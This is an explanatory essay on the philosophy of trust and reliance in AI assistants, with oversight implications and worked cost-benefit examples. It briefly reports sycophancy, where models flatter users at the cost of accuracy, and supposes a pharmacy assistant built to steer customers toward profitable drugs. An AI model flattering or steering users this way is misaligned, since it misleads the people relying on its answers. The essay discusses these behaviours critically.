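# How users should treat AI assistants' answers, and what that means for oversight

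## What it means to rely on, trust or defer to an answer

AI assistants are general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions and give advice in conversation. People ask them about health, money, work and the news, and often act on the answers without consulting another source. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about how much weight users should give these answers, partly because they mean different things by "trust". The disagreement also affects oversight, the arrangements by which people can detect, correct and take responsibility for a system's errors, because any checking that users don't do must be done by someone else or is not done at all.

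A woman who takes prescription tablets for her blood pressure has hurt her back, and she asks an assistant whether she can take a common painkiller with them. The assistant says the combination is safe at normal doses, explains in two sentences how each drug works, and suggests taking the painkiller with food. She takes both drugs.

In doing so she relies on the answer. Reliance is the least disputed notion in this field. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition that relying on a person, an artefact or a natural process to do something means acting on the supposition that it will do it. This doesn't require confidence. If the woman feels uneasy but takes the tablets anyway, because the pharmacy is shut and her back hurts, she is still relying on the answer.

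Trust is an attitude that the woman may or may not have towards the assistant. Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted, and Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, point out that each can occur without the other. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her, though she did not deserve it. Conversely, prejudice about a speaker's race or gender can lead a listener to distrust someone who deserves trust. In the medicines case, the assistant's trustworthiness depends on how often it gets drug questions right, whether it flags doubtful answers, and how the company that develops it tests and corrects it, regardless of how comfortable the woman feels relying on it.

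She might also defer to the assistant, which means giving its answer special weight because she thinks it is better placed than she is to get the matter right. Suppose she half remembers a warning about painkillers on the leaflet that came with her tablets. She can defer to the assistant and still give the warning some weight. If she lets the answer replace her own reasons, so that she gives the warning no weight at all, philosophers call this preemption. Deference doesn't require warmth. For example, a taxpayer can defer to a hostile inspector on what the tax code says.

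### Reliance plus something

Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase of Katherine Hawley's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses. The modern argument over what the factor is goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier imagined a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there. They no longer trust the strangers around them, but they can still count on those strangers' fear of the new security guards. On her account, they have lost their reliance on other people's good will towards them, as distinct from those people's habits, fears or interests.

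Baier also gave the field its standard test for telling trust from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, because they had only been relying on him. In 1994, Richard Holton made this difference part of his definition of trust, on which to trust someone is to be ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they come through. A climber who can take either a rope or a partner's hand, and thinks them equally reliable, is trusting only if they take the hand.

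The betrayal test is rougher than its popularity suggests. Baier wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that most of the later literature ignores the possibility of being let down. That possibility may be the useful one for assistants, since a user can feel let down by a bad answer without supposing that anyone was disloyal. Some trust also seems to leave little room for betrayal. Parents who lend a teenager the car to encourage responsibility, while half expecting misuse, can hardly claim betrayal when the misuse comes. People also talk of being betrayed by things. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* collects cases of climbers who trust a rope and earthquake survivors who can no longer trust the ground, and Tallant's *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't* argues that people really do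 trust inanimate objects, even if orthodox theories imply otherwise.

If the painkiller makes the woman ill and she feels betrayed, her feeling is some evidence that she trusted something, but much weaker evidence of what she trusted. Goldberg explains such cases by saying that anger at a failed device is really directed at its designers. Nguyen replies that this cannot cover every case, because a climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know that rope's history, and the manufacturer's intentions don't settle it. Both points apply to an AI assistant, which has a developer with intentions and also a record of errors that the developer did not intend.

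The best-known candidate for the extra factor is good will, but it faces familiar objections. Onora O'Neill noted that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any particular good will. Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Russell Hardin instead based the factor on self-interest: a trustworthy person wants the relationship to continue and so treats the other person's interests as part of his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone can keep a relationship going while ignoring any interest the other person won't notice. This objection also applies to an AI company that wants to keep its subscribers, since that gives it a reason to make answers accurate and perhaps also a reason to make them pleasing.

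*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Hawley's view, which explains trust by commitment instead. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Neither attitude fits where there is no commitment. If a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers, that person relies on the colleague but has no complaint on a day when nothing is left. If the two have planned to eat together, and the colleague knows that the other is counting on it, a missing lunch calls for an apology. It is debatable whether anyone has made a commitment to the woman with the tablets. A developer that advertises its assistant for health questions has arguably made one. A developer whose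 terms of use rule out medical advice could deny having made one, even though its product gives such advice to anyone who asks.

Good will and commitment both seem to require a mind, or at least an agent. Karen Jones held in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", among which she counted firms and government bodies. This leaves open whether an assistant is machinery. A more permissive approach distinguishes two kinds of trust. Paul Faulkner's *Testimony and Trust* describes a predictive sense, in which trusting is relying on something and believing that doing so will turn out well, as when one trusts the ice to hold. His richer sense adds the expectation that the other party ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason. The last main candidate defines trust as the absence of monitoring, a readiness to rely on something without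 gathering further information, which doesn't require the thing trusted to have an inner life.

All of these candidates require competence. In *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, Hawley (2015) emphasised that trust needs more than good intentions. Besides the schemer and the liar, she described the terribly nice person whose word is unreliable because he overestimates how much he knows. She also described the opposite vice, of hedging everything and volunteering nothing for fear of being wrong. Assistants can fail users in both ways. A confident wrong answer about the painkiller is an example of the first, and only telling the woman to see her doctor, when the facts are plain, comes close to the second.

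### Why a wrong answer can read like a right one

An assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Given the woman's question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. Developers also train the model on judgements of which replies are better, which largely accounts for the helpful tone and orderly layout. Many assistants can also search the web or write out working before they reply. When the training text contains plenty of correct statements about the two drugs, a likely continuation will usually be correct. But the basic procedure has no separate step that checks the finished sentence against the facts of pharmacology. Searching and further training can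 make errors rarer, but they don't add that step.

An answer can therefore have the right form and the wrong content. Replies about drug combinations commonly give a verdict, a mechanism and a word on dose, and a model can produce all three even when its training has taught it nothing reliable about the pair in question. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that language models present fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and that users then treat fluency as a sign of reliability. Professionals make this mistake too. In one case the paper mentions, lawyers unknowingly filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. A pharmacist who is unsure will often hesitate or look up the answer, and the customer learns something from the pause. The woman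 with the tablets gets no pause that she can interpret in this way. Her wording may also matter, because models tend to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy, which is known as sycophancy. Asking "it's fine to take these together, isn't it?" may therefore draw a yes more readily than a neutral question would.

### Four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and the user follows or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes when an assistant replies that the combination is safe.

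| | She follows the answer | She rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Appropriate reliance: she takes both and her back hurts less | Underreliance: she goes without a painkiller she could have had |
| **The answer is wrong** | Overreliance: she takes both and risks harm | Appropriate reliance: she avoids a harmful combination |

The table classifies what people do. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise treat overreliance as a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind that makes the behaviour more likely, as do other factors such as the wish to save time. Real answers don't always fit the table, since a reply can be right about the drugs and wrong about the dose.

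Suppose an assistant answers 95 of 100 such questions correctly. A user who follows every answer overrelies five times, while one who rejects every answer underrelies 95 times. Relying appropriately every time requires some way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The two errors also differ in severity, since an untreated backache is usually less serious than a dangerous interaction, and in how easily people notice them. If a risky combination does no visible harm that day, the woman concludes that the answer was right and asks with less hesitation next time.

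Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, named both errors long before chatbots. In a 1997 paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley defined *use* as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is leaving good automation idle, and *abuse* is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people who must work with the result. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits.

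The old vocabulary applies fairly well to assistants, but the decisions are on a smaller scale. An operator decides whether to leave a machine running, while someone consulting an assistant can decide separately about every reply. Watching the navigation system was also part of the crew's job. The woman has no such job and no training in pharmacology, and she has no second source to check the answer against unless she looks for one.

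Four views of the right stance draw on these distinctions. The first is that people may rely on assistants but should not trust them, because trust belongs to relations with agents who can care or commit themselves, and that responsibility for errors therefore stays with the humans who build and deploy these systems. The second is that trust is reliance with less checking, so the right amount depends on how often the assistant errs and how much effort a check takes. The third is that evidence about an assistant and its developer can justify trust, as a licence and a good record do for a doctor, and that oversight should produce such evidence. The fourth is that users should defer to an assistant that is better informed than they are, so more effort should go into establishing when it is. These views differ largely on questions of fact. If users' trust does not follow accuracy, their confidence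 is a poor guide to when they can stop checking. If they cannot recognise wrong answers, telling them to be careful will protect few of them. Disclosures about an assistant's sources, limits or degree of certainty might fix these problems, or might reassure people without informing them. It also matters whether people can keep overseeing a system they have come to trust, and whether users, deployers, developers or outside auditors are in a position to do the remaining checks.

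## The view that assistants should be relied on but not trusted

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which later inspired the proposal for the EU's AI Act. That same year Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the group, called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) take his remark as the sharpest statement of the common position that people may rely on AI systems, even heavily, but that trust is the wrong attitude towards them.

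There are two separate arguments for this position. The conceptual argument is that only certain kinds of things can be trusted, and AI systems are not among them. The practical argument is that trying to make people trust these systems has bad effects, whatever trust is.

### The conceptual argument

In Zanotti and colleagues' summary of the conceptual argument, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, good will or moral obligations towards the person trusting it. AI systems have none of these, so they cannot be trustworthy. People often miss that they cannot be untrustworthy either, since that also requires motives, such as a swindler's bad ones. Applying either word to an assistant would be a category mistake, like giving a number a colour.

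*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Ryan begins with three families of theories about trust. On rational accounts, to trust someone is to predict, from the evidence, that they will do something. Affective accounts add that the person will do it out of good will. Normative accounts add instead that the person ought to do it and is open to blame if they don't. Ryan then breaks these theories into five components and considers whether AI can satisfy each. Here are his verdicts, applied to the woman who asked whether she could take a painkiller with her blood pressure tablets.

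| Component | In the painkiller case | Can AI satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | She expects a right answer | Yes |
| Competence | She believes the assistant is able to answer drug questions | Yes |
| Vulnerability | A wrong answer could harm her | Yes |
| Possible betrayal | A wrong answer could betray her, and not just disappoint her | No |
| Motive | The assistant answers out of good will, or because it owes her a right answer | No |

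Ryan supports the claim about betrayal with the examples of a computer that won't start, a lift that is out of order and a dog that tears up the sofa while its owner is at work. He thinks all of these can disappoint people but none can betray them. The philosopher Herman Tavani offers a harder case, imagining a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. His wife needs to get to hospital, but the robot refuses his order to drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, since its program left it no other option.

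Ryan argues that an AI system does not care about anything it decides. Engineers can program it to imitate concern, but it cannot feel anything about someone counting on it. It also cannot take responsibility for a failure, which normative accounts of trust require.

That leaves the rational account, whose three conditions AI does satisfy. Ryan finally denies that this account describes trust at all. He borrows a case from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they could trust him, which Ryan finds absurd. He also cites Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may still differ over whether to trust them. For example, former enemies who sign a peace treaty have to trust each other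 to some extent despite their history.

Hatherley (2020) reaches the same conclusion in *Limits of trust in medical AI* by comparing two cases. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday and relies on her to do so again. Brendan, who is in chronic pain, goes to the GP who has looked after him for 15 years. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on, because his doctor takes on an obligation to try to help when he asks. Hatherley argues that an AI system cannot take on such an obligation. If it misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people look for someone else to blame, such as the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that people can rely on an AI, as they rely on the sun to rise, but cannot trust it.

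He worries about what patients could lose. Patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment. Little of this changes if AI remains an instrument for the doctor to interpret, like a stethoscope. But if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, they may be obliged to defer to it, and patients will then depend on something that cannot reciprocate their trust. Someone who asks an assistant a medical question at home is already using AI as more than a doctor's instrument, because no doctor interprets the answer for her.

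For oversight, the most useful part of the conceptual argument concerns responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued that it is unfair to blame the makers of a learning system for what it does, since they do not fully control it. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. He also distinguishes reliance from trust with the example of eBay, whose users rely on the website to work but trust the company to deal with fraud. Similarly, the woman can rely on the assistant's answer while trusting or distrusting the company behind it. Ryan would replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and demand trustworthiness from the organisations that use it.

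### Where the conceptual argument is weak

The argument depends mainly on dismissing the rational account, and that step comes close to assuming what it should prove. Anyone who thinks that trust is confident prediction, or reliance without checking, can say that the women in Potter's case do trust their employer to behave, just not to respect them. Zanotti and colleagues make the general point that philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust as well as how to define it, so there is no agreed set of cases against which to test the definitions. The betrayal test is too rough to settle the disagreement.

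Their own proposal starts from what the notion of trustworthy AI is for. They describe systems that detect skin cancer from images as well as specialists do in tests, though some of these systems perform significantly worse on dark skin. If people call a system reliable because of its test results, they can miss this problem, as well as whether anyone can explain a diagnosis or answer for a wrong one. They therefore want a separate notion of trust for AI that shares a core with trust between people. Both kinds of trust require reliability and also some ethical assurance for the person exposed to risk. That assurance comes from good will or obligation between people, and from fairness, transparency, respect for the user's autonomy and human oversight in the case of AI. *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* (2024) makes the same reply and adds that talk of trust in AI need not be literal.

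This makes the phrase "trustworthy AI" respectable, but it doesn't show that an assistant cares about anyone or owes them anything, and Zanotti and colleagues don't claim that it does. The remaining dispute is partly about vocabulary, which Ryan thinks matters because calling a machine trustworthy moves responsibility away from people. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* raises the same concern but predicts that the phrase will stay in use. The concern is reasonable, but neither work demonstrates the effect. A company can also escape blame through terms of use that rule out medical advice, whether it advertises its assistant as "trustworthy" or "reliable".

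Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, but assistants now handle almost any subject. Handling more subjects doesn't in itself give an assistant motives, and nobody can sue an assistant or strike it off a professional register. Still, the premise that AI systems lack motives and obligations applies to particular machines, and philosophers would have to defend it again if the machines changed enough.

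### The practical argument

Giacomo Zanotti, who led the 2023 defence of "trustworthy AI", argued two years later that trust itself should not be the goal. The two positions are compatible, since engineers can try to make a system deserve trust without trying to make people trust it. OwnYourAI's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, a vendor's summary of his 2025 article in *AI & Society*, gives the argument in three points.

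Zanotti starts from the idea that trust is a complicated psychological state, and that many of the things that influence it have little to do with whether a system deserves it. Human-like traits may be one of these influences. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, found four articles that agreed that such traits raise patients' trust in chatbots and medical robots. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people making simulated life-or-death decisions often changed their minds to match random advice from AI agents that had introduced themselves as fallible. Habit may matter too. In *Trust and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Striano and Zanzotto (2025) think that users extend to generative AI the trust they learned to place in deterministic technology, such as a calculator that gives the same correct sum every time. They add that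 a confident, human-sounding style makes this mistake easier. They reject the view that such trust is misplaced because AI lacks moral agency, so their case doesn't depend on Ryan's.

Zanotti also argues that some widely used methods of building trust are ethically questionable and fit badly with the aims of trustworthy AI. Developers have a commercial incentive to build trust. According to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, computer scientists build AI in ways they hope will make people trust it, so that more people adopt it. Improving the answers is hard, and a developer with that goal will usually find it easier to improve how they are presented.

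Suppose a developer adds a sentence of sympathy about back pain to every reply on painkillers, and 20 more users in every 100 follow the advice as a result. The sentence carries no information about drugs, so assume it persuades people equally whether the advice is right or wrong. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, 19 of the 20 additional users follow a right answer and one follows a wrong one. If it is right only 60% of the time, the sentence still persuades 20 more users, but 12 follow a right answer and eight follow a wrong one.

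The example also shows that winning trust is not always bad for users. With the better assistant, 19 people get relief they would have gone without, and whether that outweighs the one wrong answer depends on how dangerous that answer is. The remaining objection is to how developers win trust. The 2019 guidelines required AI systems to leave people in control of their own decisions, and a developer who persuades people with something irrelevant to whether the answer is true does not do that. Plain language and a clear layout are different, because they help the woman understand the assistant's claim and judge it better.

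Zanotti's last point is that trust may lead people to stop monitoring systems whose risks are considerable and in many cases largely unknown. Zanotti and colleagues had already described the mechanism in 2023, when they discussed an account of medical AI by Ferrario and others. On that account, a doctor at first relies on the system while revising her beliefs about it in light of its results and what colleagues report. She trusts it once she stops revising those beliefs and simply relies on it. She will then miss errors that appear later or that affect a kind of patient she has not yet seen. Assistants add a further difficulty because developers replace the underlying model from time to time, so a user who has stopped checking may later be relying on a different system from the one she checked.

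None of this requires a view about machines' motives. The practical argument and the conceptual one are slightly in tension, because Zanotti's point about monitoring concerns trust as a state in which people stop checking, which is very close to what Ryan refuses to call trust. Someone can therefore accept either argument and reject the other. The practical argument is also more vulnerable to evidence, since it would lose much of its force if trust turned out to follow accuracy closely, or if people who trusted a system kept checking it.

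### What developers would have to do

If the practical argument is right, developers should leave out features meant to win trust, such as claims to care about the user, a human name and face chosen to put people at ease, or a staged pause that suggests thought. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws lessons from Singapore, partly supports this position. It recommends that developers and those who deploy a tool warn people, where the context calls for it, against attributing human qualities to it. It also recommends that they emphasise reliability, because the validity and usefulness of the tool's outputs are what matter ethically. It still allows for trust in the developers and health professionals involved.

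Success would then mean a low rate of error. A developer of a health assistant would count the dangerous drug combinations it missed and break the figure down by language, age and medical condition, since a good average can hide a failure like the one on dark skin. The developer would not treat user satisfaction ratings or surveys of users' trust in the product as evidence of quality, because both can rise while accuracy falls.

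Zanotti and colleagues want systems that nobody can fully explain to be assessed constantly for as long as they are in use, because a test before release covers only the inputs that the testers thought of. In practice, pharmacists might review a sample of real answers every week, users could report harm, and a named person could withdraw the feature. Ryan's argument implies that an organisation has to answer for what the monitors find.

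This design has drawbacks. Hatherley lists patients' willingness to reveal sensitive information among the benefits of trust. If the woman would have told a warmer assistant about her kidney disease but not a colder one, the colder one may give her worse advice. A developer that gives up persuasive features on its own may also lose users to those that keep them. That is a reason for a common rule, and perhaps for doubting that voluntary restraint would last.

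### Users who trust anyway

Mark Coeckelbergh has argued that machines can seem to people something like social partners, and that a "quasi trust" can develop whether or not the machine meets the philosophical criteria for trust. Tec de Monterrey's *Should We Trust AI?* reports a similar observation from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He finds it interesting that people trust ChatGPT so highly when it hallucinates, or makes things up, and thinks they should not trust the technology much.

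Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced. He may be right, but this changes little for the people who trust the assistant. A woman who learns that she is "merely relying" on it will not look up the leaflet any sooner. The conceptual argument is therefore of little use as advice to users, but it helps courts and regulators know where to look when something goes wrong.

Zanotti can answer the objection more easily, because his argument starts from the fact that people do trust these systems for poor reasons. But the objection still limits what the design can achieve. Even without the sympathy and the human name, people will trust an assistant that has answered 50 questions well, or one that merely writes well. A developer can avoid adding to that trust but can't prevent it. So any plan for oversight has to work when users trust the assistant, including when that trust is misplaced.

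### Trustworthiness without a mind

The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp instead reject the premise that trustworthiness requires motives. They define it as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and hold that artefacts have obligations because they have functions. A knife's function is to cut, both because its designer intended it to and because earlier knives cut well, which benefited people and helps explain why knives still exist. If the designer's plan is bad, the function that comes from this history of success takes priority. Trustworthiness is also a matter of degree, and context determines which tasks count and how dependably the system must perform them. An assistant might be trustworthy as a source of recipes but not as an adviser on drugs.

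This account fits AI assistants fairly well. If people keep using an assistant because its answers have been correct and useful, then a made-up drug interaction is a failure by that standard, even though the software ran exactly as written. The account doesn't require assistants to have good will, and it gives a single reason why policy documents list both safety and explainability as marks of trustworthy AI.

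The functional test of trustworthiness has a problem when an assistant's function is hostile to the user. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant that dependably steers customers towards the most profitable painkiller, even when they don't need one. Steering customers is arguably the assistant's function in both senses, because its designers intended it and because the chain keeps the assistant running for its past success at it. The assistant therefore looks trustworthy by the functional test, but a customer with a bad back would be foolish to trust it.

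A defender could reply that only benefits to users can create the relevant function, or that the assistant has other obligations, such as not to exploit people. Either reply would give the right verdict, but the definition would then depend on a judgement about whose interests the system ought to serve, which the notion of function does not provide. Hardin tried to provide it by requiring that a trustworthy party treat the other person's interests as part of its own.

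The same example shows a problem with Ryan's preferred phrase, "reliable AI", because the pharmacy's assistant is reliable at selling painkillers. Anyone who measures success by reliability must therefore specify what the assistant should do and for whom, and a developer who decides this alone may choose whatever suits the company. This is why Ryan needs trustworthy organisations behind reliable machines, and why an auditor would have to examine what a company has built its assistant to do as well as how often it succeeds.

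### Nobody can check everything

If trust means unmonitored reliance and people should never trust an assistant, it seems to follow that they must check every answer, which few people could do. The woman would need a pharmacist or a reference book each time, and if she had either, she would have less reason to ask the assistant.

The best response is to separate monitoring a system from checking an answer. A team that samples thousands of replies can discover that an assistant handles one class of drugs badly, and correct it, even if no individual user checks anything. Zanotti's point about monitoring applies fully to such a team, because if its members come to trust the system and stop looking, nobody else is likely to catch the errors. But applying the same point to each user and each answer would make assistants close to useless.

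But a user who leaves the monitoring to others is relying on the assistant without checking, so she still trusts it under the definition that the practical argument depends on. She is also relying on the monitors to be competent and to act on what they find, which is a kind of trust in an organisation that even Ryan allows. Sampling finds patterns of error, but she can't learn from it whether this evening's answer about her own tablets is wrong. She would have to check that herself, and whether the check is worth doing depends on how long it takes and how much a mistake would harm her.

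## The view that trust is reliance with less checking

Zanotti fears that trust will lead people to stop monitoring AI systems. Other philosophers accept this link but think trust is often worth having, because checking takes time and attention that people need for other things. On their view, the less someone checks an assistant while relying on it, the more they trust it. People can then decide how much to trust it by considering how often it is wrong and how much effort a check takes, without settling whether it has motives.

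The idea is older than the debate about AI assistants. Ferrario quotes Baier, whose own theory of trust rests on good will, as writing in 2013 that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". In 2010, Mariarosaria Taddeo had published a formal model along these lines for "e-trust", the trust between artificial agents that communicate with each other. She argued that e-trust is a property that reliance can have, much as loudness is a property of a conversation, rather than a separate relation. In her model, e-trust reduces the effort that an agent spends on reaching its goal. Ferrario, writing with Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò in 2023, extended this model to all reliance, whether on people or machines.

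It follows that anyone who relies on an assistant also trusts it at least a little. Accounts that define trust as reliance plus something else, by contrast, allow reliance without trust. The view also differs from Ferrario's earlier account, in which a doctor trusts a medical system once she stops revising her beliefs about it. That account makes trust all-or-nothing, whereas here it varies with how much she checks.

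### What people want from relying on AI

Ferrario argues that people who rely on AI expect their reliance to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. Reliance is efficient if it doesn't waste time, effort or attention, and calibrated if people rely on the system because of what it can actually do.

He explains efficiency with the example of Bob, a hospital lung specialist who uses an AI system to help decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. But he keeps rereading its documentation, comparing its specifications with the latest research, and interrupting colleagues on their rounds for second opinions. He has even asked a data engineer to build him an interface for inspecting the model's retraining schedule. The other specialists make equally good decisions with far less work. A table counting the right and wrong answers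 each doctor followed or rejected would miss this difference. Bob's extra work seems to be what people mean when they say that he doesn't trust the system.

Reliance that is appropriate only by luck is not calibrated. Suppose someone follows an assistant because she likes its manner, never checks it, and happens to get only right answers. Her reliance is appropriate and efficient, but it would continue unchanged if the assistant became less accurate. Ferrario therefore wants reliance to result from the system's trustworthiness, which he defines as a capability that gives people reasons to rely on it with a high level of trust. Accuracy, safety, robustness, fairness and transparency all contribute to this capability. Bob's interface takes effort to use, which by this definition of trust lowers his trust for now, but what he learns from it may justify fewer checks later. Even calibrated reliance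 sometimes fails, because a generally accurate system can still misread a particular scan.

These definitions also affect how researchers should evaluate a new feature. Ferrario imagines a study that gives some doctors a standard system and others a version that explains its predictions, then follows both groups as they use the systems repeatedly. The explanations might lower trust at first, because reading them takes effort, but still lead to better decisions and less checking in the long run. A developer who measured trust only in the first week might therefore remove a useful feature.

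### Putting a number on trust

The formal account combines monitoring with the user's expected gain. Suppose a traveller holds a $250 ticket and finds the same journey on sale for $200. An assistant tells him his ticket is fully refundable, so he could cancel it, buy the cheaper one and save $50. If the assistant is wrong, he will have paid for both tickets and be $200 worse off.

Let q be his confidence that the answer is right, G his gain if it is, and L his loss if it isn't. His expected gain from relying on the answer, which the 2023 model calls the stakes, is:

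S = q × G − (1 − q) × L

If he is 95% confident, S is 0.95 × $50 − 0.05 × $200, or $37.50. The model also assumes that more monitoring means less trust if his view of the assistant's reliability stays the same, and that higher stakes mean more trust if the monitoring stays the same. The model only compares cases with the same possible gain and loss, so the stakes can rise only when the user becomes more confident. The second assumption therefore doesn't imply that a bigger refund would make anyone trust an assistant more.

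One of the simplest formulas that satisfy these assumptions gives trust as 1 / (1 + m/S), where m is the cost of the monitoring the user plans. Unlike the full model, it ignores that planning a check should itself make the user more confident. If the traveller plans ten minutes of reading, which he values at $3, his trust is about 0.93. If he behaves like Bob and plans $30 worth of enquiries, it falls to 0.56. If he plans the $3 check but is 99% confident, S rises to $47.50 and his trust to 0.94. So trust can grow even where a hospital or an employer requires a fixed set of checks, as Ferrario says of Bob.

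When monitoring is zero and the expected gain is positive, the formula awkwardly sets trust at 1, whatever the user's confidence. The woman who uneasily takes the painkiller because the pharmacy is shut can't check anything, so by the formula she trusts completely. The broader account can describe her as having low confidence and therefore little trust. Ferrario acknowledges that the framework still needs an account of how people estimate probabilities, and that nobody has yet tested its numbers systematically. At present the formula is more useful for showing what the definition implies than for measuring trust.

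### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Bob's colleagues may simply have stopped wondering about the system, and might not think of themselves as saving effort by checking it less. Nguyen describes this state of mind, and defines trusting something to do a task as an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept the thing's performance at once and to deflect doubts about accepting it. The attitude can give way, but only to stronger reasons than would ordinarily count against believing an answer.

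A novice climber can rely on a rope without trusting it. Halfway up a wall, a beginner depends on the rope and has good evidence that it will hold, but can't stop worrying about it. In one training method, climbers jump off from just above their last anchor repeatedly until they are bored, then do the same from a little higher. Eventually they stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb. Trust can also be lost while reliance continues. After another driver hit him head-on, Nguyen thought no worse of drivers in general and relied on them as much as before, but he could no longer do so without suspicion.

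Nguyen's account also explains why people feel betrayed by objects. When people stop questioning an object, they come to rely on it much as they rely on parts of themselves, so he compares their reaction when it fails to how they react to a failing memory or a shaking hand. A car's steering or a computer mouse that stops responding provokes a sharper reaction than a collapsing bookshelf, which is merely annoying. Someone who has asked an assistant about every ache for a year might feel betrayed by one bad answer without imagining that the assistant was ever loyal. Durán and Pozzi regard talk of trusting objects as figurative, but Nguyen argues that even then there must be a reason why people choose this metaphor. He doesn't claim that all trust works this way, and he accepts that trust in people often involves good will or commitment too.

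The two accounts usually agree, because people who stop questioning a source also tend to stop checking it, but they differ in some cases. The uneasy woman questions the assistant's answers even though she never checks them, so on Nguyen's account she doesn't trust it, which seems right. Conversely, a doctor could complete every check his hospital requires without once considering that the system might be wrong, and a hospital that counted completed forms would still record plenty of monitoring. Nguyen better describes what trust is like, but his account doesn't tell anyone how much checking to do. Weighing the benefits of checking against its drawbacks is more useful for that.

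### A rule for checking

Neither philosopher gives a rule for deciding whether to check a particular answer, but one follows easily from the idea that a check should be worth the effort. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the effort of checking.

If the traveller follows the answer without checking, his expected loss from error is p × L. If he checks first, he pays c and loses L only when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so his expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when:

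p × d × L > c

The left-hand side is the value of the check. Suppose the traveller checks the answer by reading the fare conditions. This takes $3 worth of his time and has an 80% chance of revealing an error if there is one, since he might misread them. The table also includes a saver who asks whether she can move her pension without a tax charge and would lose $20,000 if the answer were wrong.

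| Question | p | d | L | Value of the check | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket refund | 5% | 80% | $200 | $8 | $3 | Check |
| Ticket refund, more accurate assistant | 1% | 80% | $200 | $1.60 | $3 | Don't check |
| Pension transfer | 1% | 80% | $20,000 | $160 | $3 | Check |

For the ticket, checking is worthwhile if the assistant is wrong more than about 1.9% of the time. For the pension, the threshold is about once in 5,300 answers. So the same person can sensibly follow an assistant without checking on one question but insist on checking the next. This fits the view that trust is a property of each act of reliance, and it makes "do you trust the assistant?" a poor question unless it specifies a task.

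The value of d matters as much as the error rate. Suppose the traveller asks the assistant whether it is sure, and this exposes only one error in ten. When p is 5%, asking is worth $1. If asking takes 50 cents' worth of effort, the net benefit is 50 cents, compared with $5 for reading the fare conditions. He should choose the check with the largest net benefit, which won't always be the easiest one.

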